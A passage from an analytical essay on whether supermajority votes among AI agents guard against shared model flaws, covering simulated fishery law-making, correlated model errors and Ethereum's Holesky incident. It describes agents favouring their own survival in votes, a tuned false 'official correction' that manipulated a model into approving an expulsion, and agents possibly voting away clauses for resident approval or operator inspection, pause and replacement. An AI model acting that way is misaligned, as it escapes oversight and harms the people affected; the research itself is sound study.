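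A proposal to drop the cooperative's approval clause would make a good test, but the experimenters would need a range of such amendments. They would also need harmless and useful ones written in the same style, because otherwise an electorate that rejected everything would look safe.

They would also need a uniform electorate for every model. Suppose that one of four models has a quirk of training that makes it always approve the damaging amendment, while agents on the other three each approve it independently one time in five. The mixed electorate has three agents with the quirk and seven without it. The chance that the amendment passes is then:

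| Votes required | Ten agents with the quirk | Ten agents without it | Mixed electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0.6% | 14.8% |
| 7 | 100% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 100% | Less than 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 100% | Almost 0% | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold has no effect in the first column and a large effect in the last. But the mixed electorate is less safe than ten agents on a sound model, so an experiment that compared it with only one uniform electorate could favor either, depending on which model the uniform electorate used. Mixing is useful because an operator may not know which model has the quirk. If the operator picks one of the four models at random for all ten agents, the amendment has a 25% chance of passing at any threshold. With the mixed electorate and a threshold of seven votes, the chance is 3.3%. Real agents might not vote independently even when they run on different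 models, and the experiment would have to measure whether they do.

All ten agents should first vote in private, without discussion, even if the result is certain before everyone has voted. A full tally shows whether the amendment would have passed if the threshold were six, seven, eight or ten votes. The experimenters should also tell some groups the threshold in advance, because an agent might approve more freely if it expects others to block a bad proposal. Each group should vote on each amendment many times from a fresh start, to show whether the agents always vote the same way or only tend to.

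A second round could let the agents talk before they vote, which would show how much of their agreement comes from persuasion. In a third round, the experimenters could give the agents that approved the amendment a correct and complete account of the harm to the residents, then ask them to vote again. Any that still approve probably share a preference, whereas a switch to refusal would suggest that the earlier approval came from a shared error.

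## GovSim-SelfGovern: agents on one model vote laws down

Agents running on the same model can reject most of each other's proposals. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated fishery in which five agents write laws and vote on them. Over 120 runs, the agents enacted 531 of 2,171 proposals, or 24.5%. By contrast, the Claude agents that Akkil and colleagues studied cast 98% of their votes in favour.

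In each run, copies of a single base model fish, discuss, draft the laws, summarise them for the ballot and vote. Every rejected law therefore got too few votes from copies of the model that wrote it. Rehm used eight models from four developers, with five runs per model at each of three levels of scarcity.

### How the agents legislate

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and the fish left uncaught double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven tons a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. In the easiest version the capacity stays at 100 tons, so the group can catch 50 tons a round and needs only 35. In the hardest version the capacity falls to 56 tons and the sustainable catch to 28, which is enough for four agents but not five. A third version provides just enough for all five, if they save some of the early surplus.

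Each round, after fishing and talking, each agent may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move savings between agents or expel an agent. The software tests each law on a copy of the game and lets the agent that proposed it fix errors. Voters then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a preview of its immediate effects. A law passes by simple majority and runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

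The low pass rate doesn't show how often the copies disagreed, because a law fails whether it loses 5–0 or 3–2. Voters may also have rejected duplicates, since up to five proposals could compete in a round. The four models that wrote more than 300 proposals each passed 15% to 21% of them, while GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 64 and passed 80%. Votes on expulsion are more informative, because one voter stands to lose something the others keep.

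### Copies divide when a law names its victim

Laws whose preview named an agent for expulsion passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35% for limits on catches. Agents almost always wrote expulsion laws in general terms, for example by removing agents according to their place in a list, and learned only from the preview whether the law would remove a peer or themselves. Agents on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own law 85% of the time when the preview named a peer and 3% when it named the voter itself. In seven of the eight models, agents were more willing to vote for their own law when it would remove a peer than when it would remove them.

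Identically trained agents can split this way because each copy favors its own survival in the game. Their shared disposition therefore leads them to prefer different outcomes.

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gives weaker evidence of the same effect from a law-making game. Five copies of a model each proposed a rule for a legal dilemma and then voted for one proposal. An agent earned ten points if its own proposal won. Copies of Llama2 voted for their own proposal 87% of the time and copies of Qwen3 74%, whereas no model exceeded 44% in groups of ten different models. Part of that gap comes from group size, since an agent voting at random would pick its own proposal twice as often in a group of five as in a group of ten. A tie also gave every agent five points, so all the copies earned points when each voted for itself.

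Self-interest doesn't explain most of the no votes in the fishery, however. In the hardest version, agents named in an expulsion law voted for it 6% of the time, and the agents it would spare voted for it only 18% of the time. If only the named agent had objected, a law expelling one agent would usually have passed by four votes to one, but only one of the 27 such laws passed. On most of these ballots, the copies agreed with each other in voting no.

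Only one law in that version passed after its preview listed more than one victim. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved it by three votes to two, and it removed four of the five. Three of the agents that would have to leave voted for it, and the only agent that would stay voted against it. A 70% rule would have required four votes and blocked the law. Yet this group was the only one of 40 in the hardest version to reach the last round without anyone starving, so a higher threshold would have protected the members' places but hurt the group. Rehm tested only simple majorities and did not let agents amend a constitution, so we don't know how the agents would have voted if they had known they needed four votes.

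### A change of wording can move every copy

To study the effect of wording, Rehm had the models vote thousands of times, outside the game, on one fixed law that expelled a single named agent, either the voter or a peer. Some ballots opened with a note. One note praised cooperation and promised that communal survival would reward sacrifice, while another told the agent to put its own survival first. In the hardest conditions, 91% of voters accepted their own removal after the first note and 2.5% after the second. Without a note, 34% did.

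The paper's abstract attributes this swing to "a single sentence of framing", but each note is several sentences long. The note about duty also endorses expulsion, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Still, between 70% and 100% of each model's voters accepted removal after reading the note about duty, and no more than 10% did after reading the one about self-interest. An electorate with eight different base models would have had little protection against a prompt shared by all its members.

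Averaged over all three levels of scarcity, the notes also changed how far the victim's vote differed from the others':

| Note on the ballot | Approve a peer's removal | Approve own removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% |
| Duty to the community | 56% | 51% |
| Self-interest | 63% | 1% |
| Removal requires due process | 23% | 5% |

The duty note almost eliminated the gap between victims and bystanders, mainly because it led more victims to agree. A unanimity rule protects victims by giving them a veto, and this note would remove that protection about half the time. The self-interest note widened the gap from 35 points to 62.

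The due-process note stated that an agent could be expelled only after a documented violation, public evidence and a warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions, and the note lowered approval of a peer's removal by 28 points. Telling voters that the expelled agent would not survive lowered it by only 10 points. A charter that sets out an expulsion procedure could therefore give copies a common reason to reject removals that violate it, as long as nobody removes the procedure from their shared prompt.

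Timing also had a large effect. Rehm took a law that one group had enacted and varied when it would expel someone. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named a victim who would leave at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only if fish stocks later fell very low. Two thirds of the reasons they gave for their votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so most of them understood what they were approving. In a follow-up, naming the future victim lowered approval of the delayed version from 55% to 33%, still well above the 15% approval for an immediate expulsion that named no one.

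When the law delayed the expulsion and didn't name who would be expelled, voters no longer split by self-interest. They approved it 55% of the time if it would eventually remove them and 54% if it would remove a peer, although a careful reader could have used the catch figures on the ballot to work out who was at risk. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people are uncertain about who will benefit from a rule in the future, which helps those with different interests agree on it. Among copies of one model, that uncertainty can remove the only thing dividing them. Constitutional amendments are usually general and concern the future, so they resemble the delayed law more than the one with a named victim.

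Copies of the same model also tended to vote alike, which the 55% average doesn't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the immediate, named expulsion on none of 60 ballots and the delayed one on all 60. GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly all of both. If an operator picked one of the eight models at random and ran five agents on it, each voting independently at that model's rate, the delayed law would get all five votes about 24% of the time, compared with 5% if every voter approved at the average rate.

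One group did pass such a law unanimously. Its agents ran on Qwen 3.5 122B with extended reasoning, which raised the share of laws enacted in the hardest version from 24% to 62%. The preview showed all five agents staying in the game, but a line in the code checked their membership again every round. Two rounds later, the law expelled four of the five agents that had voted for it. The agents had seen only the summary and the preview, so they probably all made the same error, and no voting threshold would have blocked the law.

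An attacker can produce a shared error deliberately. Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an expulsion when fish were plentiful and nobody needed to leave. The message this search found was written as an official correction, and it falsely claimed that fish were fatally scarce, that the victim had consented and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 ballots in 40 to 37 in 40. Rehm tuned the message to this one model, and an attacker could do the same to any electorate that runs on one model.

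### Shared training may also narrow what agents propose

A vote can only decide between the existing rule and the amendments that somebody proposes. If ten copies of one model all overlook the same kind of amendment, the existing rule may survive without a vote, whether it is good or bad.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) report a possible case in *Internal vs. External*. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played a resource-gathering game, a trading game or a public goods game, in which players profit by letting others fund a common pool. They started without a constitution. Every ten turns, each agent could propose two amendments, which the group adopted by simple majority without debate. In 30 runs, no group proposed costly punishment, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. Costly punishment is a standard remedy for free-riding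 in experiments with people.

The same model did write such a rule when Niranjani and colleagues used it outside the group, in an automated search for high-scoring constitutions. One of the resulting constitutions required agents to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. Niranjani and colleagues infer from this that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members.

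That inference goes further than the evidence. Only the public goods game, which made up ten of the 30 runs, had an explicit punishment action, and the trading game had nothing like it. The run-by-run breakdown covers only rules in the final constitutions, so it would miss a proposal that the agents voted down. The search also had an advantage, because the prompt for judging its candidates mentioned both free-riding and punishment. In 29 of the 30 runs, the groups did adopt another kind of sanction, administrative penalties such as a smaller share of resources for low contributors, although nothing in the simulation enforced them. Without a comparison group on mixed models, nobody can tell whether shared training contributed to the omission.

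Leaving punishment out may not have been a mistake. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which compares people and language models playing a public goods game, the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 but slightly lowered those of the models.

The agents in GovSim-SelfGovern had no such reluctance to propose sanctions. Expulsions of a named agent made up 17% of their proposals, compared with 47% for catch limits and 30% for welfare laws. But proposals varied greatly by model. Nearly half of those from Qwen 3.5 122B could expel someone, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano wrote no such laws in the main runs. With extended reasoning, Nano wrote 39. A group of agents on one model can therefore omit a whole type of proposal that the same model would make under different settings.

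Conversation can narrow proposals further. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals and estimated how many distinct ideas they produced. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The researchers attribute this more to how agents influence each other than to any limit of the models.

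Mixing models might not widen the range much either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that 25 models often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the size of this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, noting that answers to one request resemble each other even when they express different ideas. When the researchers asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers used a river, but many rarer images also appeared. They also found that changing the prompt increased variety, so an operator could try asking agents for unusual amendments before paying for more models.

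### Which protected provisions would divide the agents?

The fishery suggests that an amendment divides copies of one model if it soon leaves some identifiable agents worse off than others. In the housing cooperative, changing a clause that guarantees each agent its seat, vote or share of the computing budget could have this effect. Whether the amendment passes also depends on how many agents lose. Under the seven-vote rule, four agents could block an amendment that moved their computing time to the other six, but three could not stop the other seven from taking theirs. Whoever drafts the amendment can take this into account when choosing how many agents lose.

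The agents may disagree about a clause at one time but not at another. When Rehm gave groups in the hardest version a stocked treasury, expulsion laws fell from 23% to 6% of proposals, because the agents could cover the shortfall by sharing.

The residents' approval clause would affect all ten agents alike. Dropping it would take nothing from any of them and would save each from having to ask the residents. The same is true of clauses that let an operator inspect the agents' records, pause them or replace them all at once. Self-interest would push every copy towards the same vote on such clauses, and the people who would lose have no vote. Concern for the residents might still lead four agents to refuse, but telling voters that a peer would die had only a small effect, which suggests it may not. A proposer could also copy the delayed law and suspend the clause only "if reserves fall below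 10,000 euros".

An operator could try to create the missing conflict by judging four of the ten agents solely on how well they protect the residents. The behaviour of the agents that wrote laws in the fishery suggests that copies of one model would act differently if they had different stakes, but none of these studies gave agents a stake in the welfare of outsiders. For the plan to work, the four agents would also have to keep their separate aims when all ten read the same appeal to the common good.

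## Nine language models that carry about two votes of information

An operator who distrusts ten copies of one model could use models from several developers instead. That helps only if the models make different mistakes or have different preferences. Mistakes are easier to study because researchers can give many models the same questions and check the answers.

### A thousand questions for nine judges

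Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, every model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is asleep on a train" neither implies nor contradicts "A man is travelling to work". For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. People mostly agreed on a third of the pairs, and another third were the pairs that divided them most.

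Individually, the models were right between 64% and 72% of the time. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, and the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli then simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other language datasets, the panel scored 77.7% where independent judges would have scored 91.7%, and 88.7% where they would have scored 96.3%. The best single model beat the panel on both.

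The simulation accounted for differences in difficulty only by sorting questions into three levels, based on how much people disagreed about them. It therefore can't distinguish a flaw that the models share from a question that is hard for language models. The distinction hardly matters for a vote, because both lead several voters to make the same mistake.

### How nine votes become 2.18

Kohli expresses the overlap between judges as an effective number of votes, using a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys. Each judge gets a score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The variance of a judge's score, v, measures how much it fluctuates from question to question. The average of n independent scores has a smaller variance, v/n, because independent mistakes partly cancel out.

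Mistakes that tend to coincide cancel out less. If k judges have an average pairwise correlation of r, the variance of their total score is kv from the individual judges plus k(k − 1)rv from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average, v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number of votes is the n for which v/n equals this amount:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel carried 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Panels of five judges carried 1.96 on average, so the last four added only 0.22. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would carry no more than about 1 / 0.391 = 2.56 effective votes.

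Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the answers and making the models' output more random left the figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason in writing first lowered it to 1.94. The figure was 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two language datasets, and 1.99 on a test in which the judges chose the better of two AI-written responses.

For comparison, Kohli estimated that simulated panels of ten people carry between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Kohli randomly drew ten of the 100 human answers to each question and applied the formula as if they came from ten annotators. The comparison favors people because the answer key was their own most common answer, so the people as a group could not be wrong in the way the models could.

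### What a supermajority of the nine was worth

Goodin and List's argument for high thresholds is that a larger margin gives more certainty. Kohli reports accuracy for every way the nine votes could split, which shows how much certainty each tally gave:

| Judges behind the leading answer | Questions | Leading answer correct | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 319 | 90.9% | Almost 100% |
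| 8 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 159 | 64.8% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 176 | 61.4% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 145 | 46.9% | 74.0% |

On the other 23 questions, no answer got five votes. The rows for seven, six and five votes combine several splits, such as 7–2 and 7–1–1.

An answer that received seven of the panel's nine votes was right less than two thirds of the time, though the same vote from independent judges would have made it almost certain. Even a unanimous vote was not enough to be 95% sure of an answer. Raising the threshold still helped, since the leading answer was almost twice as likely to be right with nine votes as with five.

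All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these questions and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. An amendment vote has only two options, yes and no, so nine voters who are all wrong would always be unanimous.

Some of these mistakes may be differences of interpretation. Of the 51 questions, 36 came from the third of the sample that divided people most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the answer that Kohli counts as the panel's error. The models were also quick to call two sentences contradictory. If ten agents all read the word "approval" in the cooperative's charter more loosely than most residents do, the residents would lose their protection whether or not the agents are mistaken, which may be hard to say.

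High thresholds can do better on other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so a unanimity rule would have let through a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. It would also have blocked the correct answer whenever even one model got the question wrong.

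### Why the effective number can't be compared with a threshold

Ten agents with 2.5 effective votes can't be treated as two or three independent agents when calculating how often they would pass an amendment, because groups with the same effective number can have quite different chances of passing one. The two groups of ten voters described earlier, one with a shared draw and the other with a varying approval rate, both have a pairwise correlation of one third, so both have 10 / (1 + 9/3) = 2.5 effective votes. Yet the group with the varying rate passes more proposals than the other at a threshold of seven but fewer at ten.

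The formula measures how much the average vote fluctuates, but the effect of a supermajority threshold depends on how often nearly all the voters vote the same way. Estimating how often this happens from pairwise correlations requires a further assumption. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that each model has a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and that the model makes an error when its score falls below a cutoff. The correlations between the hidden scores then determine how often all the models make an error together.

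Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, checked this assumption on 67 models from 21 providers, including 2026 releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A version of the bell-curve method predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of 330 competition maths problems, but they all failed on 17, or 5.2%. The method was accurate for pairs of models, but it underestimated shared failures by more as the group grew. Chen attributes this to a few questions that every model gets wrong, which is the same pattern as the shared draw.

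With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Question format also mattered a great deal. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions by multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, all the models tested failed on ten of them. A yes-or-no vote is closer to multiple choice, because a model that doesn't understand a proposal can still vote the right way by luck. However, models that all fail an open question may give many different wrong answers, whereas voters who all misjudge a bad amendment cast the same wrong vote and pass it.

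### Buying from more developers

In Kohli's panel, models from different developers were almost as alike as models from the same one. The average correlation was 0.39 between developers, compared with 0.44 for both the OpenAI pair and the Meta pair. Each of the three most similar pairs came from two different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

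Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) help explain this result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using two public leaderboards. On Stanford's leaderboard, which covered 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's, which covered 349 models and mostly used questions with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

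Sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Stanford's leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but the regression implies that two models agreed on errors 13.5 points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. An operator who buys the best model from each developer may therefore be buying the models most likely to fail together.

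Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An operator who counted voters by developer would have treated them as separate.

The overlap persists in newer models. Chen measured 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. By Kish's formula, the 15 models amount to 2.0 effective votes on the first set and 2.4 on the second. Again, models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than models from different developers.

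Mixing models is still better than repeating one. Chen compared repeated attempts by the single best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, with a group of different models of similar quality, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. At those correlations, ten attempts by one model would carry 1.2 effective votes, and ten different models would carry 2.1. Three different models were also 2.7 points more accurate on average than three attempts by the best one. The advantage depended on the models being about equally good. Across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, by 2 points on the mixed questions and 10 on the harder ones.

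Judgments about real events show a similar overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, which would make the three worth 1.2 votes. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported in earlier research on human forecasters.

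Part of that correlation comes from Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither was biased or had any contact with the other. A high correlation can therefore come from shared ignorance as well as from shared misconceptions.

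Models may also make the same errors because they read the same misleading evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama judging the outcomes of questions on prediction markets. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the documents they retrieved were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. If the cooperative's accounts left out the losses that the approval clause had prevented, ten models from ten developers could all conclude that the clause had never prevented any.

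On questions that mislead every model, using more diverse models would gain the cooperative almost nothing, even if their votes were fully independent. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 35 expert-level yes-or-no questions, and they were right only 10% to 28% of the time. If ten independent voters are each right 28% of the time, at least seven of them will choose the wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 72% for ten identical voters.

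### Giving each agent a different role

Giving agents different roles costs much less than adding models, but it did little to divide the Claude agents in Emergence World. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) examines how roles affect an agent's reasoning. Three agents on one small model, Qwen2.5-14B, solved 100 school maths problems as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Software converted their written reasoning into lists of numbers and scored how similar the lists were, where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. The average score was 0.888. By a related measure, the three texts contained 2.17 independent directions out of a possible three.

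That number looks like Kohli's 2.18, but it measures the wording of the reasoning, while Kohli's measures errors. Three explanations of one sum will use many of the same words and figures even if the reasoning differs. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used different software to compare answers, found that model answers to the same request typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. The experiment with roles suggests that they changed the agents' reasoning only slightly, but it did not test whether a sceptical verifier would vote against an amendment that the other two agents supported.

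Roles can make agents sound more different than they are. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety across all the answers nearly tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which is small enough to be chance. The cooperative's agents could likewise give ten varied speeches about the approval clause and then all vote the same way.

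### Do models from different developers want the same things?

Most of these measurements use questions with right answers, so they show shared errors. Models that make the same mistakes in maths may still disagree about whether to spend residents' money without asking.

In one experiment with no right answers, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the five models 10,000 strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs of models made the same choice more often than expected by chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score corrects for any general tendency to choose one letter, so the models must have reacted similarly to particular strings. The researchers attribute this to shared biases, though a simple habit, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string, might also explain it. The experiment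 shows that agreement doesn't require shared knowledge, but such arbitrary choices provide little evidence about values.

Screening job applicants is closer to an amendment vote, because it involves judgment and affects people who have no say. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated up to 20 firms filling the same job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, which amounted to a unanimous vote against them by models from five companies. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some applicants were presumably a poor fit, so part of this agreement was justified.

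The evidence for a common outlook is weaker in open-ended writing. Schaeffer and colleagues object that *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Their stricter comparison reduced the reported similarity, but answers to the same request still passed the study's threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as answers that expressed different ideas. Wenger and Kenett did include people in a 2025 study of creative tasks, and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did. But models that give similar creative answers, such as comparing time to a river, could still disagree about a decision like a spending limit.

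Rehm's fishery experiments are more relevant, because the models there voted on rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano took opposite sides on the delayed expulsion law. If each model voted the same way in a mixed group as it did there, four agents on Nano would be enough to block the law under a seven-vote rule, even if all the others ran on Haiku. Yet the note about communal duty swayed all eight models, whoever built them. An operator choosing models for the cooperative would therefore learn more from testing how each one votes on the approval clause than from checking who built it, provided the test used the same prompts that the agents would later read.

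## Ethereum: a two-thirds vote among validators running the same software

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in common. Its decisions need two thirds of the vote, and its voters run software that several teams write separately. The voters, called validators, each deposit a stake in the network's currency, ether, and in May 2023 there were more than 560,000 of them. They take turns proposing blocks of new transactions, and they attest to, or vote for, the blocks that pass their software's checks.

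Validators' votes count in proportion to their stake. In each 6.4-minute epoch, they vote on a checkpoint in the record. If validators holding more than two thirds of the stake attest to the checkpoint, it becomes justified. If the next epoch's vote also succeeds, the checkpoint becomes final, and reversing it would be extremely costly.

Each validator relies on two programs, an execution client that checks transactions and a consensus client that handles voting. Competing teams write both kinds from a shared specification, so an operator can choose among five or more of each. Validators that use the same client share its bugs, much as agents built on the same base model share its quirks.

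The damage a bug can do depends on the client's share of the stake, as eth2book.info's *Diversity* sets out:

| Share of stake on the faulty client | What the bug can do |
|---|---|
| Less than one third | The other validators still finalise blocks |
| More than one third | If the client goes offline, nothing becomes final |
| About half | The record can split into two versions, and each can become final after three to four weeks |
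| Two thirds or more | An invalid block can become final, possibly within 13 minutes |

The split happens because Ethereum gradually reduces the stakes of absent validators when nothing has become final for more than four epochs. In each version of the record, the validators on the other version count as absent. Once the absent half has lost half its stake in that version, the validators who are present hold two thirds of the remaining stake and can finalise blocks alone.

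In the housing cooperative, blocs of four and seven agents have similar powers. In January 2022, 68.1% of Ethereum's validators appeared to be running a single consensus client, Prysm, so they may have formed a bloc big enough to finalise blocks alone.

### Holesky, February 2025: an honest supermajority for an invalid block

Three execution clients together produced a wrong supermajority on Holesky, a network where developers tested changes before making them on the main one. On 24 February 2025, the developers activated the Pectra upgrade there. It required execution clients to recognise new validators' deposits by the address that received them. That address differs between networks, but the shared specification, published in Ethereum Improvement Proposals, listed only the main network's address.

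Geth, Nethermind and Besu, three of the five execution clients, had the wrong setting for Holesky. Geth's developers say in *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that they had set no address. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some of the faulty clients used the main network's address. Either mistake made a client miss deposits on Holesky, so clients with different errors accepted the same invalid block. Erigon and Reth rejected it.

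ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* records how close the invalid version came to being final. At 22:44 UTC, 49 minutes after the upgrade, 65% of the eligible stake was voting for it. ChainSafe, which develops the consensus client Lodestar, controlled about 6% of the stake, and an unrelated bug had taken many of its validators offline. The team rushed to restart them so the upgraded network could finalise blocks. But they all ran Geth, so they joined the invalid version, which became justified with 71% of the stake.

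One more successful round could have made it final. ChainSafe shut down all its validators at 23:24 to prevent this, and the team behind Lighthouse, another consensus client, had already shut down its own. People outside the vote stopped the supermajority by withdrawing their own software's votes.

They had a reason to intervene because the clients disagreed. Seri-Levi writes in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that users reported errors about invalid blocks, and developers found the cause within an hour. Erigon and Reth had too little stake behind them to stop the vote, but the fault came to light because they rejected the block. If all five clients had overlooked the deposit, the network would have agreed on the invalid block without an error message. Having agents built on different models vote could help the cooperative in the same way, provided that someone investigates when one model's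 agents vote no and can suspend an amendment that has already passed.

The validators did not need to collude. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* argues that the bug made honest validators behave like adversaries. A limit on each client's share might not have helped, because three clients failed together. In *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, Data Always (2025) counted 377 blocks on the main network in December 2025 that proposers had built with their own execution clients. Geth built 46% of them, Nethermind 31% and Besu 17%. Each was well short of two thirds, but together they built 94%.

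*Majority Fork Protection* proposes splitting control of each validator among several operators running different clients. If too few of them agreed on a checkpoint, the validator would abstain. Suppose such validators held 30% of the stake and all abstained. Even if 90% of the remaining stake backed an invalid version, that version would have only 63% of the total, less than the two-thirds it needs to become final. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on which clients the operators run. If three of four operators must agree, operators running Geth, Nethermind and Besu could have outvoted a fourth running Reth.

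Besu's developers drew the simpler lesson that a client should stop with an error when a setting is missing instead of relying on a default. On Holesky, this would have taken most of the network offline but would not have produced a supermajority for an invalid block. The cooperative could likewise tell its agents to abstain whenever the charter doesn't cover something they need to know. An abstention would count as a no vote, as it did in Emergence World.

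### Two weeks to undo the vote

The developers soon corrected the setting, but the votes were harder to undo. Ethereum slashes validators that sign contradictory votes, taking part of their stake and removing them from the network. This deters validators from backing two versions of the record at once. But on Holesky, honest validators that had helped justify the invalid version also risked slashing if they switched to the valid one.

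By 26 February, the valid version was getting only four to eight of the 32 blocks expected in each epoch, according to the *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*. A day later it had about 10% of the stake. On 28 February developers asked operators to switch off the safeguards that prevent contradictory votes and accept the slashing. Slashing would remove their validators, leaving those on the valid version with a larger share of the remaining stake. EtherWorld estimates that 400,000 validators lost stake this way. CoinDesk (2025) reported that finality returned on 10 March, two weeks after the upgrade.

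This was possible partly because stakes on a test network have no real value. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) describes a participant who doubted that the main network could recover the same way. He argued that its stakers would not accept the slashing of a majority and that users would give up on a network that went three weeks without finality.

### Why separately written programs fail together

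Long before Ethereum, engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This method, N-version programming, assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, under instructions not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

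Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 tests. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They did not think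 the specification had caused the shared faults they studied, whereas the teams on Holesky had worked from a specification with a gap in it.

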